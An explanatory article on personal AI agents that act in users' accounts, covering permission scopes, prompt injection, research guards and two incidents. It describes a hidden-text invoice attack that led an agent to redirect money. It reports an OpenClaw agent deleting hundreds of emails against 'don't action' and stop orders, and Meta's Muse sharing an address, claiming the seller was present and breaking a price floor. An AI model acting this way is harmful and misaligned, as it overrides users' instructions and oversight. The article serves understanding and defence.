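# AI assistants that read screens and act across applications: permissions, consent and security

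## What these assistants can reach and how they act

A personal AI agent is a software assistant that carries out tasks in its user's own accounts and applications, such as answering email, changing calendar entries, filling in web forms, booking tables and flights, and buying things. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps. A chatbot stops after answering a request, but an agent runs the same sort of model in a loop (Associated Press, carried by Boston 25 News, October 2026), so it can take many steps in a row, some of them while the user is away.

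These assistants need access to do any of this, and the user has to grant it. Every permission has a scope: which actions it covers, on which data, towards whom, within what limits and for how long. Users usually grant a much broader scope than the task requires, partly because of how the agents work and partly because of how email services, websites and operating systems hand out access.

### The products in late 2026

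In July 2025 OpenAI offered paying customers an early assistant of this kind. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as an "agent mode" with its own virtual computer, two browsers, a command line and links to services such as Gmail. OpenAI now marks that post as outdated, and its *GPT‑6 Astra* lists ChatGPT Work among the current products. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work as taking on long jobs across apps and files. At the end of September 2026 OpenAI added dots, agents that keep running in the background. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

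Meta had released Muse, a free agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp, in the United States a little earlier that month. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has been in beta since 11 August 2026 and is a team of agents that sign in to the user's existing tools. Instinct, from the San Francisco startup Spear Street Technology, was still invitation-only in autumn 2026; users text or phone it. Anthropic makes Claude Cowork, which works on the user's own desktop computer, and Claude in Chrome, an extension that acts in the user's own browser. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, drew wide attention in January 2026. Forbes BiH's *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom* reports that it promised to run a person's digital life once it had full access to the computer and accounts. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal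 AI agent*.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which developers often call the harness, does everything else. One turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the model's input: the maker's general instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools with a short description of each, and a record of what has happened so far.
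2. The model writes its next output. This is either a message to the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance "search mail" with the words "table Friday".
3. The harness reads the tool call and applies whatever rules it has. It runs the call, refuses it, or stops and asks the user.
4. The harness adds the result to the record. The result may be a list of emails, a web page or a picture of the screen.
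5. The next turn starts from the longer record. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, the user interrupts, or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

The difference between steps 2 and 3 matters for permissions. At step 2, a maker can make a bad tool call less likely by training or instructing the model to ask before it acts. OpenAI relied partly on this for the ChatGPT agent of July 2025, which it trained to ask before making a purchase. A check at step 3 works on the tool call itself, after the model has written it and before anything happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, applies permission rules to tool calls at this point, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says more generally that measures inside the model shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on its surroundings determine what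 it can reach.

The record that grows at step 4 creates two weaknesses. First, it holds the user's request, the maker's instructions, strangers' emails and the text of web pages in one continuous sequence. Training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight, but nothing in the record separates them from the rest. Second, the model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness has to shorten or summarise the record and may lose an instruction from the beginning.

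### Connectors and access tokens

A connector lets the agent call a service directly instead of through a screen. Most large services handle permission through a standard called OAuth. The agent's maker sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, such as Google's, where the user sees a list of the permissions requested and approves them. Google then issues an access token, a long string of characters that the harness attaches to each later request. The agent never needs the user's password, and the user can revoke the token without changing the password.

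Through a connector, the agent receives structured records: the sender, date, subject and body of an email, or the start, end and guests of a calendar entry. It can do only what the service offers to outside programs and what the token covers, which makes connectors the easiest route to police. The service uses ordinary code to check the token on every request, and it rejects a "send" from a token that covers only reading. The harness can add a second check, since a call to "send mail" includes the recipient and text in readable form.

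Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a choice between letting Muse only read mail and letting it send mail too. Owners of a dot can write Custom Rules that set which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. According to Digital Trends, a dot does its unprompted background research through read-only connections.

The weakness of these tokens is that they grant broad access. Google's ordinary read permission for Gmail covers the whole mailbox, and its usual permission to edit calendar events covers all of the user's calendars. Tokens separate reading from sending fairly well, but they rarely limit an assistant to the emails relevant to its task. Anthropic's engineers also point out that a tool hosted elsewhere may behave differently after the user has approved it, so a decision made at installation may no longer be appropriate.

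Revoking a token stops new requests but does not necessarily delete copies that the agent's maker has already stored. Inc. Russia reported in 2026 that disconnecting a mailbox from Instinct does not by itself delete the stored messages, and that the user has to request their deletion separately.

### A browser already logged in as the user

Many websites offer no connector, or none that can do what the user wants. The agent can then use the website itself, in a browser where the user is already logged in. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. As long as the cookie is valid, the website treats those requests as the user's own, including any the agent makes.

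Assistants gain access to a user's accounts in several ways. Claude in Chrome works in the user's browser, where the user is already logged in. With the ChatGPT agent of July 2025, the user took over the agent's remote browser, typed the password and handed control back. OpenAI said it did not collect what users typed while they had control. Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and, according to Meta, uses them without seeing them. These arrangements protect the password much more than the account, because an agent in an open session can read and press whatever the user could.

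The agent sees the page either as a picture or as its underlying structure, a tree of headings, links, fields and buttons called the DOM. It can do anything the site allows that user to do, and no token limits its access. The agent's clicks look much like the user's to the website. Some sites ask again for a password or a one-time code before a large change, which helps unless the code goes to a mailbox the agent can read. Otherwise, the check has to be on the agent's side: a list of permitted websites, a filter on network traffic, or a pause before the harness submits a form.

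### Computer use through the screen

Computer use goes further and treats the whole screen as the interface. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take in screenshots, accessibility trees, browser structure or terminal output and send back clicks, keystrokes and commands. When an agent works from screenshots, the harness captures the screen and passes the image to the model. The model chooses the next action, such as pressing "Change booking", and then locates that button in the image, which researchers call grounding. The harness clicks that point, waits, and takes a new screenshot. If a window moves between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on something else.

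Operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen, so that screen readers can speak it aloud to blind users. The tree lists each element's role, label and current value, for example a button labelled "Change booking" that is enabled. An agent that reads the tree can press an element by name instead of guessing its coordinates. But some programs provide poor descriptions or none, so agents often combine the tree with screenshots. A tree or a web page's structure may also contain text that isn't visible on the screen.

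These assistants are attractive because they can work on platforms that have no clean programming interface. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises this ability, and Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* says the same of Instinct, whose model learned to use a phone and a computer as a person would. The agent can do whatever can be done with a mouse and keyboard, and it sees whatever is on display, including a private message that pops up while it fills in a form. Inc. Russia reported that Instinct can also receive cursor movements and keystrokes.

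Permission checks are hardest to apply when an assistant acts by clicking on the screen. A connector call has a name and a recipient, but a click has only screen coordinates, and clicking the same point may close a window or pay a bill. The harness must work out what is under the pointer, usually by using a model. The operating system can check a few things by rule, such as whether a program may record the screen or read files, but these permissions apply to the whole program, whatever the task. Full Disk Access on macOS is one example. According to Boston 25 News, Apple wrote on 2 October 2026 that it would add new controls to macOS because agents can reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding.

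Most products combine these routes, which can undo a limit set on one of them. In July 2025 the ChatGPT agent's connectors were read-only, so it could use them to summarise an inbox but not to send email. Once the user had logged in to the same mail service in the agent's browser, the agent could send email there, though OpenAI required the user to watch while it did so. Someone who sets a connector to "read only" may therefore still need to check which accounts are logged in elsewhere.

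### The user's own machine or a computer in the cloud

An agent on the user's own computer works with the user's real files, programs and sessions. This is convenient, but a mistake can delete a folder or change a system setting. Huang and colleagues compare this setup with two alternatives. A cloud workspace leaves the user's machine intact but requires the user to move data and context to a provider. A second computer bought for the purpose is safe, but it is expensive and cut off from the user's actual work.

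By late 2026 most of the new consumer agents ran in the cloud. Muse, dots, Grok Bot and Instinct all work from remote computers, which also lets them keep working when the user closes the laptop. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* presents this separation as protection from damage that an autonomous agent could do. It does protect files on the user's disk, but it doesn't protect the user's accounts. For example, restoring the remote machine to an earlier state does not recall an email the agent has sent.

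When an assistant runs in the cloud, the provider also holds the user's data and sign-ins. Meta gives each Muse its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from other people's, and a second agent called the Sentinel must approve anything that leaves it. Meta also announced a later version in which only the user holds the encryption key, so Meta could not read the contents. This implies that the first version lacks that protection. Grok Bots share one cloud computer.

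Claude Cowork runs on the user's desktop, but code that the agent writes runs in a virtual machine with access to little beyond a folder the user chooses. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Access to the folder can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. According to Anthropic, the agent can reach only this folder until the user adds connectors. After that, the limits also depend on the connectors' scopes.

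### Four terms from computer security

Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated it in 1975 for computers that many people shared. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants, because an error or a break-in can damage only what the program can reach.

Ambient authority is the access an agent has, whatever its task, because it runs in the user's account or session. According to Huang and colleagues, on an ordinary desktop this includes browser cookies, keys for remote servers, access tokens, private files and routes into internal company services. An agent that only has to rename some photographs can reach all of this, though agents in the researchers' tests accessed only a small part of it.

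A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access and has led it to do so. Norm Hardy named the idea in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler was allowed to write in a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing file.

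Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in content such as a web page, document or email so that an agent reading it will take it for an instruction. In CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security firm Cloudsine, gives the example of an invoice with instructions in white text, which people cannot see but the agent reads. His team tried such attacks in a simulated bank. The agent followed the hidden text and redirected the money, although the system was not thought especially vulnerable.

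Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. How much harm it can do depends on its ambient authority, the permissions it holds by default whatever the task. Hardy's compiler was easier to fix, because a programmer could make it check the user's own rights before it wrote to a file the user had named. A language model receives requests and documents in the same input and has no fixed rule for telling them apart, which is a good reason to limit the agent's access from the start.

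### Moving a dinner reservation

Suppose a user tells an agent to move Friday's dinner from 7:00 to 8:30 pm. The agent searches the mailbox for the restaurant's confirmation and finds the booking number. It checks Friday in the calendar to see whether the later time is free. It opens the restaurant's booking page, enters the number, picks the new time and submits the form. Then it changes the calendar entry. The table compares the access this task needs with the access the agent would have if the user granted it the full mailbox, calendar and browser.

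| The task needs | A full grant gives |
|---|---|
| One email, to read | Every message, old and new, and usually the power to send |
| One calendar entry, to read and change | Every entry on every calendar, with places and guests, and the power to alter or delete them |
| One form on one website | Every website where the browser has an open session |
| A few minutes | All the time until the user revokes it |

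The right-hand column understates the risk, because access to one thing often brings access to another. Many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, so an agent that can read the mailbox and use a browser could get into accounts the user never connected. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out in the Boston 25 News article that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who never agreed to it.

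Carelessness does not fully explain why assistants have more access than a task needs. If a user asks an assistant to "move Friday's dinner", something has to search the mailbox, because nobody knows in advance which email contains the booking number. A narrower design could have ordinary program code run the search and give the model only the matching message, plus permission to use the relevant calendar entry and website until the task ends. But a person or program would then have to work out the right scope from the user's sentence, and do so correctly for every request.

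Limiting access to "only what the task needs" is harder with agents that run all day, because the phrase has no clear meaning when an agent's job is to look for tasks. A dot, for example, may notice an unsent invoice and prepare it without being asked. The makers sell this initiative as the improvement over earlier products. The read-only rule for a dot's background research is a sensible limit on sending, but it doesn't narrow what the dot can read.

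### Where harm comes from

Overly broad permissions do no damage by themselves, but they increase the damage when something else goes wrong. They are also what users can change most easily. Three Singapore government agencies, in guidance summarised by CNA, advise people to think about which apps they connect and to keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts altogether. This makes agents somewhat less useful, since paying bills is one of the things people want them for.

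An agent can misread or lose an instruction without any attacker being involved. Asked to move the reservation, it may cancel first, planning to rebook, and then find the later table gone. Or the user may say at the start "don't write to the guests", and by the fortieth step the harness has shortened the record and dropped that sentence. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but Anthropic has observed in its own products that more capable models are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around limits that nobody thought to write down.

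An agent can disclose information improperly even when each of its actions is allowed. For example, the agent has permission to read the confirmation email and to fill in the restaurant's form. If it copies the whole email into the box for special requests, it also gives the restaurant the user's home address and a remark about a guest's illness. A rule based only on the type of action would allow this, so the check has to cover what the text contains and who will receive it.

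Hostile content lets an attacker choose where the agent goes wrong. The booking page might carry a hidden line telling the agent to look up the user's latest bank message and paste it into the form. An agent with full access could do so. An agent with access to only one email, one calendar entry and one form might still try to follow the instruction, but it would have no bank message to paste. Hed Kovetz, a security specialist, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* in October 2026 that he would love to have such an assistant but does not trust any of the commercial ones with his email or bank details. He worries that others could exploit them, and that they might go beyond their instructions even without an attacker.

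## Meta's Muse and the keyboard sale: how far a standing permission extends

A standing permission, usually given through a button such as "Always allow", lets software take later actions without asking again. This saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but the software may apply the permission much more broadly than the user intended. A sale on Facebook Marketplace went wrong this way in September 2026.

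### The sale

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the agent handle his Marketplace listings for a day. He was curious and hoped to avoid bargaining. One listing was for a Logitech keyboard.

Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and sent him Robb's address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* (2026) describes screenshots of the chat that Robb posted, in which the buyer replied that he would try to come that night and would write before setting off, and later said he would arrive between 8 and 10 pm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically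 replied, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and offered another day before telling Robb what had happened. He told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. The two men later made up, and according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the buyer came back and bought something else. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he told the Associated Press that he might turn it on again one day. The Los Angeles Times carried the AP story on 19 October as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

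### What the screenshots, Robb and Meta each contribute

The screenshots of the chat are good evidence that someone or something on the seller's side arranged a pickup and passed on the details but, as NDTV Profit points out, they don't show why. The times are weaker evidence, because they come from the message in which Muse reported the mishap to Robb. A language model writes such a report the same way it writes everything else, and can be wrong about what it did.

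Robb said at first that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly that in similar reports the company had looked into before, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already at the building.

Robb then went through the records with Meta and, SMARTmania reports, added that Muse had asked during setup whether it could send messages to Marketplace buyers automatically, offering a one-time or a permanent permission. He chose "Allow Always". The replies followed a template containing the pickup address he had typed in himself. The Associated Press story in Boston 25 News gives a slightly different account, in which Robb had shared the address on his Marketplace profile and the "always allow" permission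 let Muse use it. Either way, Robb had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer or told anyone where he lived.

Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. According to Robb, the company also promised to explain the permission more clearly.

The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Muse had asked once, about messages, and Robb had said yes while thinking about a sale. His reading was a natural one, given Meta's announcement that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Most people would also consider telling a stranger their home address sensitive. But a Marketplace reply is neither an email nor a purchase, and Meta also advertised in the announcement that Muse can negotiate for its user. So Meta may be right that Muse stayed within the setting, but the setting may have been badly described.

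That excuse does not apply to another mistake Muse made that day. Robb had set a minimum price for a different item, and Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

### Permission for a task and permission for an action

"Sell my keyboard" is permission for a task. It specifies a result and leaves the means to whoever does the job. A friend selling the keyboard would understand much that Robb never said, such as not to tell a buyer that Robb was at home without first checking that he was.

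"Send messages to buyers" permits an action, whatever its purpose, without the limits the friend's common sense would supply. Agent developers like this type of permission because it is easy to check. Every message is the same kind of tool call, and ordinary code can look up whether the user has allowed that kind.

Robb had the task in mind when he chose "Allow Always", but the software applied the permission to sending messages. The difference was large because the assistant could use a message to confirm that the keyboard was still available, accept an offer, give out an address or claim that the seller was in. An online shop might handle these as separate functions, each with its own permission. In a chat they all go through the same tool, so permission to use the tool covers them all.

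An action permission can also be too narrow for the task. Selling a keyboard may require checking the calendar or changing the listing, and an agent permitted only to send messages would have to stop and ask for more. This is one reason people grant such broad permissions at the start. Developers can't enforce the task permission instead with an ordinary program, because a person or a model has to judge whether an action is what a sensible seller would do.

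### The sale in five parts

A permission is easier to judge when it specifies all five parts of its scope: the action, the data, the recipient, the limits and the duration. The table compares the permission Robb gave, reconstructed from what he and Meta have said, with a narrower one he could have given if Muse had offered it.

| Part | "Allow Always" for messages | A narrower grant for the keyboard |
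|---|---|---|
| Action | Sending Marketplace messages in Robb's name, including messages that accept an offer | Answering questions about the keyboard and accepting offers |
| Data | Whatever the reply template contained, including the pickup address | The description and photos in the listing, but not the address or Robb's whereabouts |
| Recipient | Anyone who wrote about any of his listings | People who ask about the keyboard |
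| Limits | None in the permission itself | No price below a floor that Robb sets |
| Duration | Until he changed the setting | Until the keyboard sells or the day ends |

Under the narrower grant, Muse could have accepted the offer without asking Robb if it was above his floor. Robb called it a lowball, so it may have been below, in which case Muse would have had to ask. When the buyer wanted to know where to come, Muse would have had to check with Robb, because the grant doesn't cover his address. Robb would then have learned that a stranger planned to visit between 8 and 10 that night. He could have agreed to share the address with this one buyer and stayed in, or proposed a café. Muse would also have needed his approval for the 9:27 message, because it stated where he was.

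The price floor and the ban on sharing the address prevent different problems. The floor alone would not have stopped a buyer who offered enough from turning up at a door nobody answered. The ban would have prevented uninvited visits, but without a floor Muse could still have sold the keyboard for next to nothing.

The $100 error suggests that giving a model a written limit is not enough. Robb had given Muse a minimum price, which the model presumably had in its instructions and failed to follow. A minimum works reliably only if the harness checks the price before anything is sent. This is simple when the site has an "accept offer" button with a price attached. It is harder in a chat, because "knock a hundred off and it's yours" gives no total for the harness to compare. Checking for an address is somewhat easier because the harness can search outgoing text for the street and house number,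 though it would miss a description such as "the tall building opposite the station".

### Approvals that hold only within bounds

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a working system that offers users a choice of broader or narrower permissions. ConLeash sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors. MCP leaves each product to obtain the user's consent, and many products ask whether to allow a tool once or always. Li and colleagues object that a tool's name is a poor guide to risk. An agent may use a file-search tool on one folder and then on the user's entire home directory, and an "Always allow" for that tool covers both searches.

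ConLeash first describes each tool call in four parts: the place the data comes from, the place it goes to, whether it is sensitive, and the effects of the call, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then compares this description with the user's earlier approvals. If *c* is the new call and *a* is an earlier approval, the rule is

*c* ⊑ *a* exactly when source(*c*) ⊑ source(*a*), destination(*c*) ⊑ destination(*a*), sensitivity(*c*) ⊑ sensitivity(*a*) and effects(*c*) ⊑ effects(*a*).

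The sign ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, a file is no broader than the folder that holds it, and permission to read is no broader than permission to read and write. All four conditions must hold, so approval to read a folder does not cover deleting a file in it or reading a file elsewhere.

In the researchers' example, an agent answering a customer's question about a product asks to search for prices. ConLeash lets the user choose between the current file and the folder of sales documents, and the user picks the folder. ConLeash turns each answer into a rule for later calls, so further searches in that folder run without another question. When the agent tries to search the home directory, which is broader than what the user approved, ConLeash asks again with new options.

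Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, and no earlier approval can override them. In the example, the user says at the start that files from outside the project folder must never go to external recipients. The agent finds a sensitive file in the home directory, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash keeps the "sensitive" mark on the data through the compression and blocks the email without asking the user.

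A language model translates the tool calls and the prohibitions into these terms, and an ordinary logic program compares them. The same description therefore always leads to the same decision. The translation is the weak point, because if the model describes a call wrongly, the program consistently makes the wrong decision.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 real MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash decided 98.2% of the 3,538 steps correctly. It got every step right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server and 82.6% of those that used several. The team also replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers, which contained 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, or 95.5%, while an "Always allow"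 for the tool caught none. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model assesses whether each call is risky, caught six, largely because it checks for dangerous operations and does not track what the user agreed to earlier. In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project and later deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as a local file operation.

The researchers used their own definition of a boundary to label the real sessions, so 95.5% measures how reliably ConLeash applies that definition, not how often a developer would have minded. The zero for "Always allow" follows from the definition, since the user is never asked again once a tool has a permanent grant. The delay of 8.2 milliseconds per step given in the abstract covers only the logic program. The model's translation took 4.69 seconds per call, which the researchers hope to cut by preparing and storing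 translations in advance.

The team also had 16 people try both ConLeash and the usual three buttons (allow, deny and always allow). Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. They seem to have been more willing to grant a lasting permission when it covered less. The group was small, and nine participants used AI agents every day, so people like Robb's less technical viewers might manage less well. Each participant also wrote three prohibitions. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 and failed on those that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos", although many people would naturally phrase a prohibition that way.

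In the keyboard sale, ConLeash could distinguish reading a listing from sending a message, and it could treat a file with the address as sensitive. But its rules cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", and they have trouble with conditions that depend on the subject matter. For example, it could not enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events because it had no way to distinguish a colleague's email domain from a stranger's. It would probably have similar trouble with a minimum price.

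### Details that fill a gap and details that widen the task

ConLeash asks the user whenever a call goes beyond the approved bounds. But many requests leave out details that the agent has to find while doing the task. Someone who says "send Anna the money for lunch" may expect the agent to look up Anna's number and the amount. The agent would be of little use if it had to ask about each detail, but if it trusted everything it read, anyone whose message appeared on the screen could get it to send them the money.

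In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) turn this into a rule for agents that operate phone apps through the screen: the agent may use information it finds during the task to fill in what the user left open, but not to go beyond what the user authorised. MobileGrail is a small model that runs on the phone and checks each action the agent proposes before the phone carries it out. Its input is the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps.

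Three steps are far too few for many tasks, so MobileGrail also keeps a short running record. One part lists what the agent may do, including details it has found to fill gaps in the request. Another part lists instructions that appeared on the screen and any actions that conflict with the authorised details. Keeping these separate prevents text in an advertisement from being mistaken for part of the user's request. The record also lists the agent's completed operations so that it doesn't repeat a payment the user authorised only once.

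In the researchers' example, a user asks for a money transfer and the agent finds the recipient's number in WhatsApp at step 2. The number goes into the authorised part. At step 6 the agent selects a different recipient, which contradicts the record, and from then on MobileGrail may step in. It must do so by step 9, when the agent presses "Confirm" and the money would leave. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to judge separately whether there is a violation and whether to block the agent. An earlier guard, OS-Sentinel, used one label for both and stopped 57.1% of harmless runs in their tests.

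The team tested MobileGrail on 210 recorded runs in which an agent did something unauthorised, each paired with a harmless run in which the user had authorised the same operation. The better version of MobileGrail recognised and blocked 76.2% of the violating actions, let 20.3% through, and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless runs at least once. Without the special training, the same small model caught 64.5% of the violations but interrupted 75.7% of the harmless runs. Google's much larger Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, catching 95.5% of the violations and interrupting 7.6% of the harmless runs, but it runs in the cloud and would have to receive every screen, including private messages.

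A second experiment tested the record itself on 35 pairs of steps. In each pair, the agent performed the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. A guard gets a pair right only if it blocks the unauthorised step and allows the authorised one. A version of MobileGrail got 22 pairs right with the full record and 7 without the part on authorisation. That part helps the model judge an action by what the user allowed instead of by how the action looks, but even with the full record the model failed on more than a third of the pairs.

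Zhang and colleagues also tested MobileGrail as a guard for a live agent in 110 tasks where the phone showed hostile content. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the agent learns why an action was blocked and can carry on with the user's request. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark includes attacks that the guard interrupts halfway in that category.

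MobileGrail's rule settles some of the keyboard case. A minimum price set by Robb is part of the authorisation, so a buyer's message can't lower it. The buyer's preferred hour is a detail that fills a gap. The address is much less clear. Robb asked for a sale, a pickup needs a place, and the template supplied one, so a guard could reasonably treat the address as a detail he had left open. It could equally rule the address out because permission to sell a keyboard didn't include sending a stranger to his home. The rule keeps outsiders from adding to a request, but someone still has to decide which gaps the user meant the agent to fill.

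### The price of narrower grants

Narrower permissions mean more questions. During Robb's sale, Muse might have asked him about the offer, then about the address, and again when the buyer arrived, and he had turned to Muse to avoid this sort of exchange. People also tire of such requests. In the study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. ConLeash eased this somewhat, since its stored approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls in the study. Delay could also lose the sale, because a buyer who waits two hours for an answer may buy another keyboard.

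Users also cannot foresee everything. Robb could have thought to set a minimum price and perhaps to protect his address, but hardly anyone would think to forbid a message claiming that they are at home. Muse suggested changing the automatic replies only after one of them had misled the buyer. Meta can more easily foresee such moments because thousands of sellers go through the same steps. By default, it could have Muse ask the seller for separate permission before accepting an offer, revealing an address or confirming a meeting, and let the standing permission cover routine replies.

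Asking Robb before sending the address matters more than asking before most other messages, because he cannot take it back once a buyer has read it. He set a new rule that night, and Muse replied that it would not confirm any pickup without his clear approval. If that rule is only in the model's instructions, it has the same weakness as the minimum price that Muse had already failed to follow.

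## OpenClaw and the deleted inbox: actions nobody asked for

Matt Robb had given Muse a broader permission than he realised, but Summer Yue told her agent to wait for her approval and it still deleted her email, with no attacker involved. Yue was trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on her own mail in February 2026. As director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

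### The inbox

Yue asked the agent to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When she connected her main inbox, the agent went straight from sorting to deleting and removed more than 200 emails before she stopped it, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

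Yue posted a screenshot of the chat, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands that searched for up to 20 messages at a time. In a comment in one command, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Another comment contained an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

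Nothing Yue typed on her phone had any effect. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all its processes. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* notes that the agent afterwards produced a message admitting it had broken her instruction and apologising. Like Muse's report to Robb, the apology is poor evidence of what went wrong because it is more text from the same model.

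Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. The screenshot is consistent with her explanation but cannot confirm it, because it shows the commands the agent ran and not the text the model was working from.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

Developers call the amount of text a model can take in at once its context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an agent's record fills the window, the harness shortens it through compaction. Vermorel, in *Context Window Compaction and Agent Safety*, considers bulk work on data the riskiest case. Products differ in the details, but compaction usually goes like this:

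1. Before each turn, the harness measures the record and compares it with a threshold somewhat below the model's limit.
2. If the record is too long, the harness gives the older part to a model and asks for a summary.
3. The harness replaces the older part with the summary. It usually keeps the latest messages word for word.
4. The next turn starts from the maker's general instructions, the summary and those latest messages. Anything the summary left out no longer influences the model.

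An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why testing on a small inbox didn't reveal the problem. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails fills only 25,000 tokens, so the harness never has to compact anything. An inbox of 400 emails fills the window. Yue's request was 19 words, or roughly 25 tokens, which is 1/8,000 of the full window. If the harness compacts the window into a 5,000-token summary and allots space in proportion to length, her request gets less than one token.

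The model writing the summary should notice that one short sentence governs all the rest, even though it takes up little of the text. But it has to pick that sentence out of hundreds of emails, many of which also contain requests and deadlines, and it may keep the goal while dropping the condition. "The user wants old mail cleared out; keep the following messages" would be a fair summary of most of the work, but a model that read only this would start deleting. The commands in the screenshot suggest that something similar happened. The agent still had a keep list and a cut-off date, but it behaved as though Yue had already said yes.

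Yue's weeks of success therefore showed only that the model followed an instruction it could still read. To find out what happened after compaction, she would have needed a test inbox large enough to trigger it.

Compaction is a weaker explanation for the ignored stop messages, although Vermorel blames it for those too. The messages were new and short, and a harness normally keeps the newest messages intact. There are at least two other possible explanations. Some harnesses hold incoming messages until the agent finishes what it is doing. Also, a command that contains a loop runs as an ordinary program and keeps trashing messages without calling the model again, so the model could not act on a stop message until the command ended.

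When a model writes a working summary for itself, it can also add instructions nobody gave it. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had done this, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

### Instructions and enforced limits

"Don't action until I tell you to" was an instruction in the model's context. Such an instruction works only if it is still in the context, the model gives it enough weight, and the model correctly interprets what it covers. On Yue's account, hers was no longer in the context. Muse presumably still had Robb's minimum price in its instructions when it offered a buyer $100 less. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that misinterpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent disabled security alerts because it mistook them for such messages.

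Developers can reduce the first risk by having the harness add certain instructions again on every turn. If Yue had put her rule in those instructions instead of in the chat, it would have survived compaction and might well have saved her emails. The model could still have failed to follow the rule or applied it incorrectly.

An enforced limit works outside the model. The harness, the mail service or the operating system blocks any action that breaks the rule, regardless of what the model has forgotten or concluded. For this reason, the developer Andrea argues that a better prompt is not the fix in *An AI safety researcher's agent deleted her inbox*.

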